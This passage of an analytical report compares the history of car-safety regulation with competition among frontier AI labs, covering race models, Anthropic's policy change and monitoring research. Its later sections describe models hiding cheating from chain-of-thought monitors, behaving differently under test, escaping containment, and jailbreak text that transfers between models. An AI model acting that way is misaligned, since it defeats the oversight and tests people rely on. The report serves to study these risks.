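Several outsiders were changing the car makers' behaviour before Congress acted. Howard Pyle, head of the National Safety Council, told Ribicoff's subcommittee that state laws were the main reason the industry had adopted seat belts, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024). Pyle opposed further federal rules on car design, so he had no reason to exaggerate the effect of legislation.

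The federal government was also a customer, buying about 60,000 cars a year and requiring 17 safety features on them. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reports that makers then adopted about half a dozen of these features more widely. A large buyer can make a safety feature cheaper for everyone, because a car maker may find it simpler to build all its cars the same way.

Lawsuits gave the makers another reason to act. By 1966 GM faced 130 lawsuits over the Corvair, a small rear-engined car. Critics blamed its early models for skids and rollovers. In *The Profit in Highway Slaughter*, published in The Progressive, Nader argued that makers took notice only when casualties threatened to cost them money, and he credited the Corvair suits with GM's change to the suspension. Whyte replies that the plaintiffs lost, dropped their cases or settled for little, and that later federal tests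 found the early Corvair handled no worse than some similar cars. Both may be right, since a company can change a design to avoid lawsuits even if it expects to win them.

The courts also widened makers' responsibility. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that GM had no duty to make a car safe to crash in. Another court disagreed in 1968, in a case about a Corvair's steering column, reasoning that makers should expect some of their cars to crash. Other courts gradually followed the 1968 ruling, so a maker could have to pay for a death caused by a badly designed interior even when the driver had caused the crash.

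### How the 1966 law changed incentives

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a single vote against it, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), the Act required officials to set safety standards and barred makers from selling cars that failed to meet them. It also let inspectors enter factories and demand safety documents, and required the government to fund research and tests and publish the results. The first standards applied to 1968 models.

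Common standards meant that no car maker lost ground to its rivals by adding safety equipment, because all of them had to fit it. If Ford alone had added $25 worth of seat belts to every car, Chevrolet could have undercut it or spent the money on styling. The standards also covered features that buyers could hardly judge for themselves, such as a steering column that collapses in a crash instead of striking the driver's chest.

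The law also made it harder to deal with defects quietly, because makers now had to tell the government and owners about a safety defect and explain how to fix it. Congress did not require them to pay for the repair until 1974. The publicity also hurt makers, because customers, journalists and lawyers learned from a recall which company had made the mistake.

GM's shares fell from $105 to $66 in 1966 and its sales fell 8 percent, which Whyte blames on the safety campaign and the discovery that GM had hired detectives to investigate Nader. The whole stock market fell that year, so safety can't explain all of the fall in GM's share price, but other companies must have learned that a reputation for indifference to safety was expensive.

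### The long argument over airbags

The airbag is a good test of whether rich companies will adopt a safety device once they know about it. The American inventor John Hetrick patented an inflatable cushion for cars in 1953. It wasn't yet practical, because the car had to detect a crash and fill the bag within a few hundredths of a second. Engineers had working systems by the late 1960s, and in 1969 federal officials proposed requiring protection that needed no action by the passenger.

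The car makers fought the proposal for years. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, asked President Nixon to relax federal safety rules. Iacocca told him in a taped meeting that shoulder harnesses and head rests were "complete wastes of money", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 Quotes*. The government postponed the requirement, and a court sent it back for more work on the crash-test dummies. GM sold about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then withdrew the option, citing weak demand.

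Officials brought the requirement back in 1977, and a new administration cancelled it in 1981. Insurers, who paid for many of the injuries, went to court. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1983 and said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. A new rule phased in automatic protection starting with the 1987 models, but makers could meet it with motorised belts instead of airbags. Congress later required driver and front-passenger airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, 45 years after Hetrick's patent.

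The federal agency estimates that front airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017. But some of the industry's doubts were justified. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed about 290 people, many of them children, and GM had warned of this in the 1970s. Airbags have also saved several times fewer lives each year than officials predicted in 1977. A more cooperative industry might have found gentler designs sooner, but a rushed mandate could have killed more children.

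### How many lives did regulation save?

American roads became much safer after 1966, but they had also been getting safer per mile for decades before.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| 1964 | 5.7 | 24.9 |
| 1966 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| 1980 | 3.3 | 22.5 |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

The Federal Highway Administration quotes the figures in the first two rows from Nader, and the rest come from federal statistics. The rate per mile fell by about 3.5 percent a year both from 1940 to 1962 and from 1966 to 1980. It had risen between 1962 and 1964, so the law may have helped to restore the earlier trend. The rate per person barely changed before 1966 and fell by more than half afterwards. It differs from the rate per mile because Americans drove more each year.

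The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credited the law and its standards with an 80 percent fall in deaths and more than 3.5 million lives saved by 2014. The 80 percent matches the fall in deaths per mile driven, and assuming that the 1966 rate would otherwise have lasted for 48 years gives about 3.5 million lives saved. Given the earlier trend, the rate is very unlikely to have stayed at its 1966 level without the law.

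Roads, medicine and driving habits account for much of the rest. President Kennedy said in 1961 that the interstate highways would save at least 4,000 lives a year when complete. Ambulance crews and trauma centres kept more of the injured alive. Deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers fell by more than half between 1982 and 2014. Millions of cars had seat belts for years before most people wore them. Seat-belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1983 to nearly 90 percent, mostly after states began requiring drivers to buckle up.

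Charles Kahane of the federal safety agency made a narrower estimate, calculating each device's effect by comparing similar crashes with and without it. He concluded in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That is about a sixth of the advocacy group's figure, and it still overstates the effect of regulation because makers introduced some of the devices before the law required them.

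### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that regulation had saved any lives. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that safer cars make accidents less harmful to drivers, who then take more risks. He used data from before the new standards to predict what the death rate would have been without them, and compared this with the actual rate. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalls that his assistant could not find any benefit. People inside cars were safer in a given crash, but there were more crashes, and more deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars cancelled out the gain.

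Critics attacked both Peltzman's data and his method. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them unstable, which matters a great deal because his whole result depends on a prediction. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the same basic model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains were far larger.

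Crandall and Graham's result is the most believable. Some drivers probably go faster in a car that feels secure, but they can respond only to protection they notice, and few think about the protection built into a steering column. Peltzman's argument is a useful warning that a safety device can shift harm onto people who didn't buy it.

Leonard Evans, a former GM scientist, raises a different objection on his website, Science Serving Society. Between 1979 and 2002, road deaths fell by 50 percent in Canada but by only 16 percent in the United States, although people in both countries drove similar vehicles. Evans blames an American focus on vehicles at the expense of driver behaviour. The comparison shows how much factors other than vehicle design can affect road deaths, but it doesn't show that vehicle standards failed, since Canadians benefited from much the same designs.

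### When safety became something to compete on

In 1979 the federal agency began publishing results from crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, faster than the legal standard required. This let buyers see differences between cars that all met that standard. The agency introduced star ratings for 1994 models, and a research institute funded by insurers began publishing results from a harder test in 1995.

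Europe's programme started in 1997. Some makers complained that its criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo earned four within months. The Rover 100 earned one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it the next year. Published scores gave makers a reason to exceed the legal minimum, which neither high profits nor Ford's advertising had done for long.

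Foreign makers increased the pressure. Imports took more than a quarter of the American market in the early 1980s, and Volvo and Mercedes-Benz used safety to justify their prices. Mercedes-Benz offered airbags from 1981. Iacocca, by then running Chrysler, made driver airbags standard on its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them himself. Foreign entry began to favour safety once buyers could recognise a safer car and wanted one. Whyte notes that imports were already gaining in 1966, when they were generally less safe than American cars.

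Makers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 the insurers' institute introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and several expensive cars did badly. Makers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved. The institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. Some makers had strengthened only the side they expected the institute to test.

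### How far the comparison with AI goes

American car makers were large enough to have the laboratories, engineers and money to protect people, but most of their lasting motive to do so came from laws, lawsuits, large customers, published results and rivals who could use those results to win buyers. Individual conviction also mattered. Ford's safety campaign depended heavily on Robert McNamara, the manager who championed it, and faded when sales disappointed. This suggests that if only a few AI labs survive, their profits would be a poor predictor of their safety spending, and outsiders' ability to see and punish carelessness would be a better one.

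AI labs may have a weaker motive to invest in safety than car makers, because more of the harm would fall on people who are not their customers. Airbags protect car buyers and their families. Pedestrians are the closest equivalent to bystanders harmed by AI, and American car makers and regulators neglected them. US safety ratings left out pedestrian protection for decades, while Europe's programme tested it from the beginning. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, partly because buyers chose taller and heavier vehicles that protected the people inside. A lab whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital faces even less pressure from its customers, who may be satisfied with the product.

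Safety is also much harder to measure in AI. Engineers can repeat a crash at the same speed and angle, and with tens of thousands of road deaths a year, statisticians can check whether cars with good ratings have fewer deaths. AI researchers have no such record for catastrophes. Models change every few months, users find new uses for them, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A public rating could still encourage labs to compete on safety, but its designers would need to keep changing the tests and keep some of them secret. Otherwise labs would have reason to improve only what is tested, like the SUV makers that strengthened only the side hit in the crash test.

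## How the number of rival labs affects speed and safety

Foreign competition eventually pushed American car makers towards safer designs, because buyers could compare crash-test results. Rivalry could work differently in frontier AI if most of the reward goes to the first lab to build a far more capable system. Most economic models of an AI race assume this and predict that a race between fewer labs would be slower and safer. The size of the predicted safety gain varies between models, and some produce exceptions.

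### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winning team's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. For example, a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

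If μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, a team can win by being slightly less cautious than its rivals. The outcome also depends on enmity (e), or how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of

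s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as teams are added because each one becomes less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n.

The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

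| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race in which close competition is dangerous when every team's capability is public. The most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. If it took more care, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. When e is 1, a lead of 0.9 means a 10 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means an 80 percent chance. Leads tend to shrink as more teams compete. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the maximum capability and n is the number of teams, so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

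More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

### When it helps to know where rivals stand

In this model ignorance is always safest, which would count against public rankings of AI models, but the result depends on the extreme assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) lets a team with a lower score sometimes win, and finds that learning about rivals has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut corners. If small leads nearly always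 decide the race, the danger from close teams is greater and public knowledge does harm. If luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is often safer than leaving each team to guess.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the losers, partly because trailing teams tend to be less careful and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where a lab in sixth place could still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

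A small lead does not seem decisive in today's market, though it could become so if a lab's best model greatly speeds up its work on the next one. Risk may be especially high when a trailing competitor catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

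In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions lower a team's score but cost no money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

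When more labs share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 120 units of resources. Two labs with 60 units each might each spend 20 on speed and 40 on safety. In the same proportions, four labs with 30 units each would spend 10 on speed and 20 on safety. But because each lab faces more rivals, it might instead spend 18 on speed and 12 on safety. Total spending on speed would rise from 40 to 72, and the winning lab would have done less than a third as much safety work as the winner in the two-lab case.

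Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. When there are more firms than this, a firm expects to lose from achieving AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

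Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of labs is above or below a threshold. With fewer labs, extra resources lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, and with more labs they raise it. This is probably because a lab with few rivals expects a prize worth protecting, so it spends part of any extra money on safety, while a lab in a crowded race spends the money on keeping up. Limiting computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few labs.

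Nobody knows the critical number for frontier AI. Labs that survive a shakeout could have larger budgets, which might make them safer or more dangerous depending on how many survive. Assuming a fixed pool is reasonable over a year or two, because advanced chips are scarce and other labs would probably take over the chips of a lab that closed. The assumption is weaker over a longer period, because investors can fund more chips and each new lab may attract its own money.

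*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes a trap in which rational competitors deploy AI even though society as a whole can expect to lose. A larger possible catastrophe creates this trap in more cases, because more deployments become harmful overall while competitors still have their own reasons to go first. Tan proposes making competitors bear more of the losses from a disaster and sharing the winner's prize.

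Models like these help explain why the head of a lab might warn about AI while building it as fast as possible. They also help explain why that person might ask for regulation, since a common limit would let each lab slow down without falling behind. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But such statements are easy to make, even for a lab that doesn't intend to slow down.

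### What a lab gives up by waiting a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Gan, quantifies the pressure on labs to race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the remainder serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

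The danger at any moment is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Going more slowly usually reduces H in Gan's scenario, because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month cuts cumulative hazard by at least

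Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | How much less a lab values the same income if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| Π | The prize that goes to the commercial winner | 3 times B |
| B | The value that every surviving lab keeps, whether or not it wins | Sets the scale |
| κ | How much a head start matters: each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ) | 0.075 |

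The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by waiting. If all the labs slowed down to arrive a month later, they would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by V. One lab slowing down alone cuts it by only V/N, since each lab causes one Nth of the hazard. That lab loses r because its income arrives later, and it also loses ground to its rivals. When the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of the prize, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of the lab's expected value, Π/N + B, the resulting loss is κ(N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB). Waiting is worthwhile if V/N is at least the sum of the two losses, and multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

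An extra lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab causes a smaller share of the total hazard, so its own restraint protects it less, and it has one more rival that could take the prize. The results for different numbers of labs are:

| Labs | Hurdle, per month of delay | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
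| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put half their computing into research. The main outcomes in the three-lab row are therefore assumptions. The only results are the differences between the rows, which also depend on those assumptions.

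If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be r, or 0.25 percent a month, because no lab would lose its place by waiting. Takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent. The formula also gives r when N is 1, so a lone lab would behave as if it were under this rule. In this scenario, going from three labs to two therefore removes 22 percentage points of risk, while going from two to one removes 47. A shakeout that left two or three labs would bring less than half of the possible benefit, and even a lone lab would count only its own losses.

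Reducing κ, the value of a head start, can lower the modelled risk as much as removing a lab. With three labs and κ at half its original value, the risk is 49 percent, slightly less than with two labs and the original κ. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later but better model should lower κ. Publishing research promptly should also lower it, since a lab can't stay ahead with findings its rivals already have.

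Restraint by one lab reduces risk much less than restraint by all three. If one lab cut its research share to the level of the common rule, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would be 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three followed the rule. The response to a small slowdown by one lab depends on how many rivals it has. With the prize at three times B, a single rival would also slow down, two would hardly react, and three would speed up if they had spare computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments by one firm, and expect rivals to slow down in response if the commitments are credible.

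### More labs, more sources of danger

The main version of Gan's model assumes that the total danger is fixed however many labs there are, so four labs together are exactly as dangerous as three at the same research share. This assumption isolates the effect of rivalry, but it is hard to believe because each extra lab is another place where a model could escape or someone could steal its weights.

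Gan also models a case where each lab causes a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original total. A new lab then adds its own danger and no longer makes the others feel less responsible for theirs. The hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 8.0 percent for four. It falls after three because each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so a head start is worth less. Each of four labs might therefore do less capability research than each of three, but the total risk still rises with every lab added, from one to five. In these cases, having fewer labs reduces risk even when it doesn't slow each lab down.

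If safety research improved, labs would move faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. If the research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, the modelled risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each month of waiting would then remove less danger, so the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent. The risk would fall only to 66 percent, which is about a quarter less benefit. Peltzman expected drivers to react to seat belts in the same way, and the offset here is also partial.

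Requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its computing into safety would lower the risk to 54 percent, and the labs would use all their remaining computing for capability research. Adding a common limit on speed would lower the risk to 4 percent. Safety audits that do not limit speed, such as those in the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, could therefore reduce the risk without ending the race.

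The labs in Gan's model don't choose how much to spend on safety, so the model can't show whether consolidation would raise that spending. It also leaves out the income labs earn from customers during the race. Its strongest result is about speed, and even that is weaker if the danger is smaller. When Gan sets the risk with three racing labs at 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

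### Why two labs might pause or race

In Gan's model, each lab picks a pace and keeps to it, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time and respond to each other. In the two-firm model, a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm has moved ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for each firm to race regardless of what the other does. Between these values, the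 same two firms could end up either keeping a safe pace or racing.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, and both firms would be better off pacing themselves. But if its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Each firm may therefore race only because it expects the other to. A shakeout that left two labs would not be enough to change those expectations.

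The two firms hold back because of the danger, so they would be more likely to race if they underestimated it. If they wait until safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's AI models only after a delay, which makes restraint harder. For a middle range of hazards, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets one firm build a big lead before its rival can respond. In this setting, knowing more about a rival makes both firms safer, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their precautions once and can't react.

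Two rival firms may also be too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can launch a product immediately or test it privately first. Launching early wins a larger share of the market, which can tempt both to launch too soon, especially if their technologies are similar. But if private tests are unreliable, each may wait for the other to try its product on the public. Both might then hold back even when launching would raise their joint profits.

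A monopoly may not launch at the right time either. In the same model, its interests match society's only if its share of the benefits equals its share of the harm. A lab that bore a tenth of any harm but kept a quarter of the benefits would launch too early. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so their results apply better to a faulty chatbot than to an AI that has escaped control.

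### The case for more competitors

Race models leave out much of what makes competition useful. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, have no customers. For harms that customers notice, such as insecure code or wrong advice, a lab with several capable rivals has more to lose from carelessness than a monopoly does, because its customers can switch.

Competitors also copy each other's good practices. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar plans within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies had done so by early 2026. Public concern and the prospect of regulation may also have encouraged these plans, but a company can more easily claim that a safeguard is impractical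 if no rival is using it.

Having several labs also helps regulators, who can compare them, and unhappy researchers, who can move to another lab. If only one lab survived, it would employ most of the people able to judge its claims.

The most serious objection to consolidation is the power it would give one company. If a single lab controlled AI that could do most valuable work, businesses and governments would have to accept its terms. The lab might gain enough influence to block laws it disliked, or use its models against political opponents. The models described here don't include this outcome among their disasters, so a lone lab that moved slowly would look very safe in Gan's calculation even if nobody could remove its managers.

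The case for competition is strongest for harms that people can see and punish, while a rare, irreversible catastrophe is the strongest argument for having fewer labs. Weakening the reward for being first would preserve more of the benefits of competition than reducing the number of labs would, and Gan's results suggest it could slow the race by a similar amount.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

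Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed this commitment, citing "a collective action problem". According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism.

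The new policy ties some of Anthropic's caution to its competitive position. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly powerful model, it will delay work as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor near that level of capability can make a strong case for its own safety, Anthropic promises to match them. The first commitment closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is.

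This is unusually direct evidence, because a leading lab has said in writing that rivalry limits what it will promise. But Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the company was responding to a loss it expected but had not yet suffered. Blaming competitors is also a convenient way to drop a burdensome promise. Anthropic gave other reasons too: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the American government was putting competitiveness first, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone.

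The change was also smaller than some headlines suggested. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. The new version didn't reduce any existing safeguard. They add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have forced it to pause.

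Anthropic's reasoning could apply even in an industry with only two labs, because one fast and careless competitor would be enough to justify it. It is therefore of little use in judging how many rivals are too many.

### Pauses and fears in late 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice, each time after failing to contain a model. The first pause lasted two weeks in August 2026. The second, from 20 September to 1 October, halted training and evaluation of the company's most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

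Short pauses show that a lab with close rivals can stop when something goes badly wrong. They aren't evidence that rivalry is weak, because a short delay only slightly reduces a lab's chance of winning. In Gan's scenario, if one of three level labs arrived two weeks later than its rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to about 32.6 percent. A year's delay would cut it to 17 percent. No leading lab is known to have stopped for close to a year while its competitors continued.

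In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

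The report is consistent with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account of firms that race despite expecting a bad outcome. It also suggests a large gap between internal and public AI models, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it can't show that competition caused the problem. A lab with no rivals could also fail to control a powerful AI system, and employees may keep working on one because they think they can fix it. Frightened staff may also be more likely than their colleagues to speak to a journalist.

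A few days later, Anthropic voluntarily held back a model, nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, whereas Johnson describes a delay in release. A lab that delays only the release gives up some sales but may keep its technical lead, because it can continue training.

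*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week pause. Investors may have approved of the caution, or taken it as a sign that the model was very powerful. They might react differently if a rival used the pause to take Anthropic's customers.

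## What a common design does to safety research and to failures

The danger from an AI race depends on both how many labs compete and how similar their models are. A common design lets researchers reuse safety methods, but it can also put the same faults in several labs' models.

### Why reuse makes safety research worth more

A merged lab can do more safety research because its results apply to more users. A shared design offers part of that benefit without a merger, as long as labs learn of each other's results. A shared design also keeps results useful for longer.

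Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitoring method costs $30 million to develop and prevents $10 million of harm a year at one lab for as long as it works. If a design change has a 10 percent chance each year of making it useless, its expected benefit is $10 million divided by 0.1, or $100 million. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected benefit is only $20 million, less than the method costs. The method would be worth developing if two labs could use it, but a lab that could not charge the other for it might still decline to develop it.

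### Which methods carry over

Monitoring a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, has transferred well between models. A second model checks this text for signs of misbehaviour, and it can be less capable than the model that wrote the text. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, for cheating on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

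Tests of monitoring also carry over from one model to another. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question and ask a monitor whether the hint changed the model's answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, scores the monitor by multiplying the share of changed answers it catches by the share of unchanged answers it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), and OpenAI used the same suite on its new GPT-6 Astra model that September.

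However, a test can be reusable without being a common standard. Davies and Bearman (2026) found in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly report results from their own private tests, which makes the labs hard to compare.

Researchers have also tried to repair reasoning that has become less informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its answer is much more likely after the reasoning that led to it than after other reasoning it wrote for the same question. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's output, so the model can't increase it by fooling a particular monitor.

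They tried this on models from two companies. Training that shortened the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had made the model harder to monitor. The repair recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on a science test while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 24 percent on a mathematics test. They had also trained Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to hide its cheating on programming tasks. The repair raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The method therefore works on more than one family of models, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

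Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal numbers, are harder to transfer between models. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in those numbers, such as one that tends to accompany deception. Each training run arranges the numbers differently, so researchers can reuse the procedure for fitting a probe but usually have to fit a new one to each model, even when the architecture is the same. Safety methods seem to transfer best when they rely on text or behaviour, so whether models reason in words may matter more for reuse than the details of the network.

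### Evidence of shared faults

Different labs' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because any two good models will agree on many correct answers. On one public leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random from three wrong answers.

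More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so a shared architecture can't fully explain the similarity. Models also learn from much of the same text, and some wrong answers would seem right to almost anyone. Whatever the cause, a lab that uses one model to check another should expect the checker to miss some of the errors that the checker would also have made.

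Attacks can also transfer between labs, but their success varies by model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) reports that text developed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on closed ones, about two-thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but the gap suggests that training can make one network much harder to attack than a similar one.

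Correlated failures aren't always worse than independent ones. Suppose that two labs' systems each have a 20 percent chance of being unsafe:

| Correlation between the systems | Both safe | Only one unsafe | Both unsafe |
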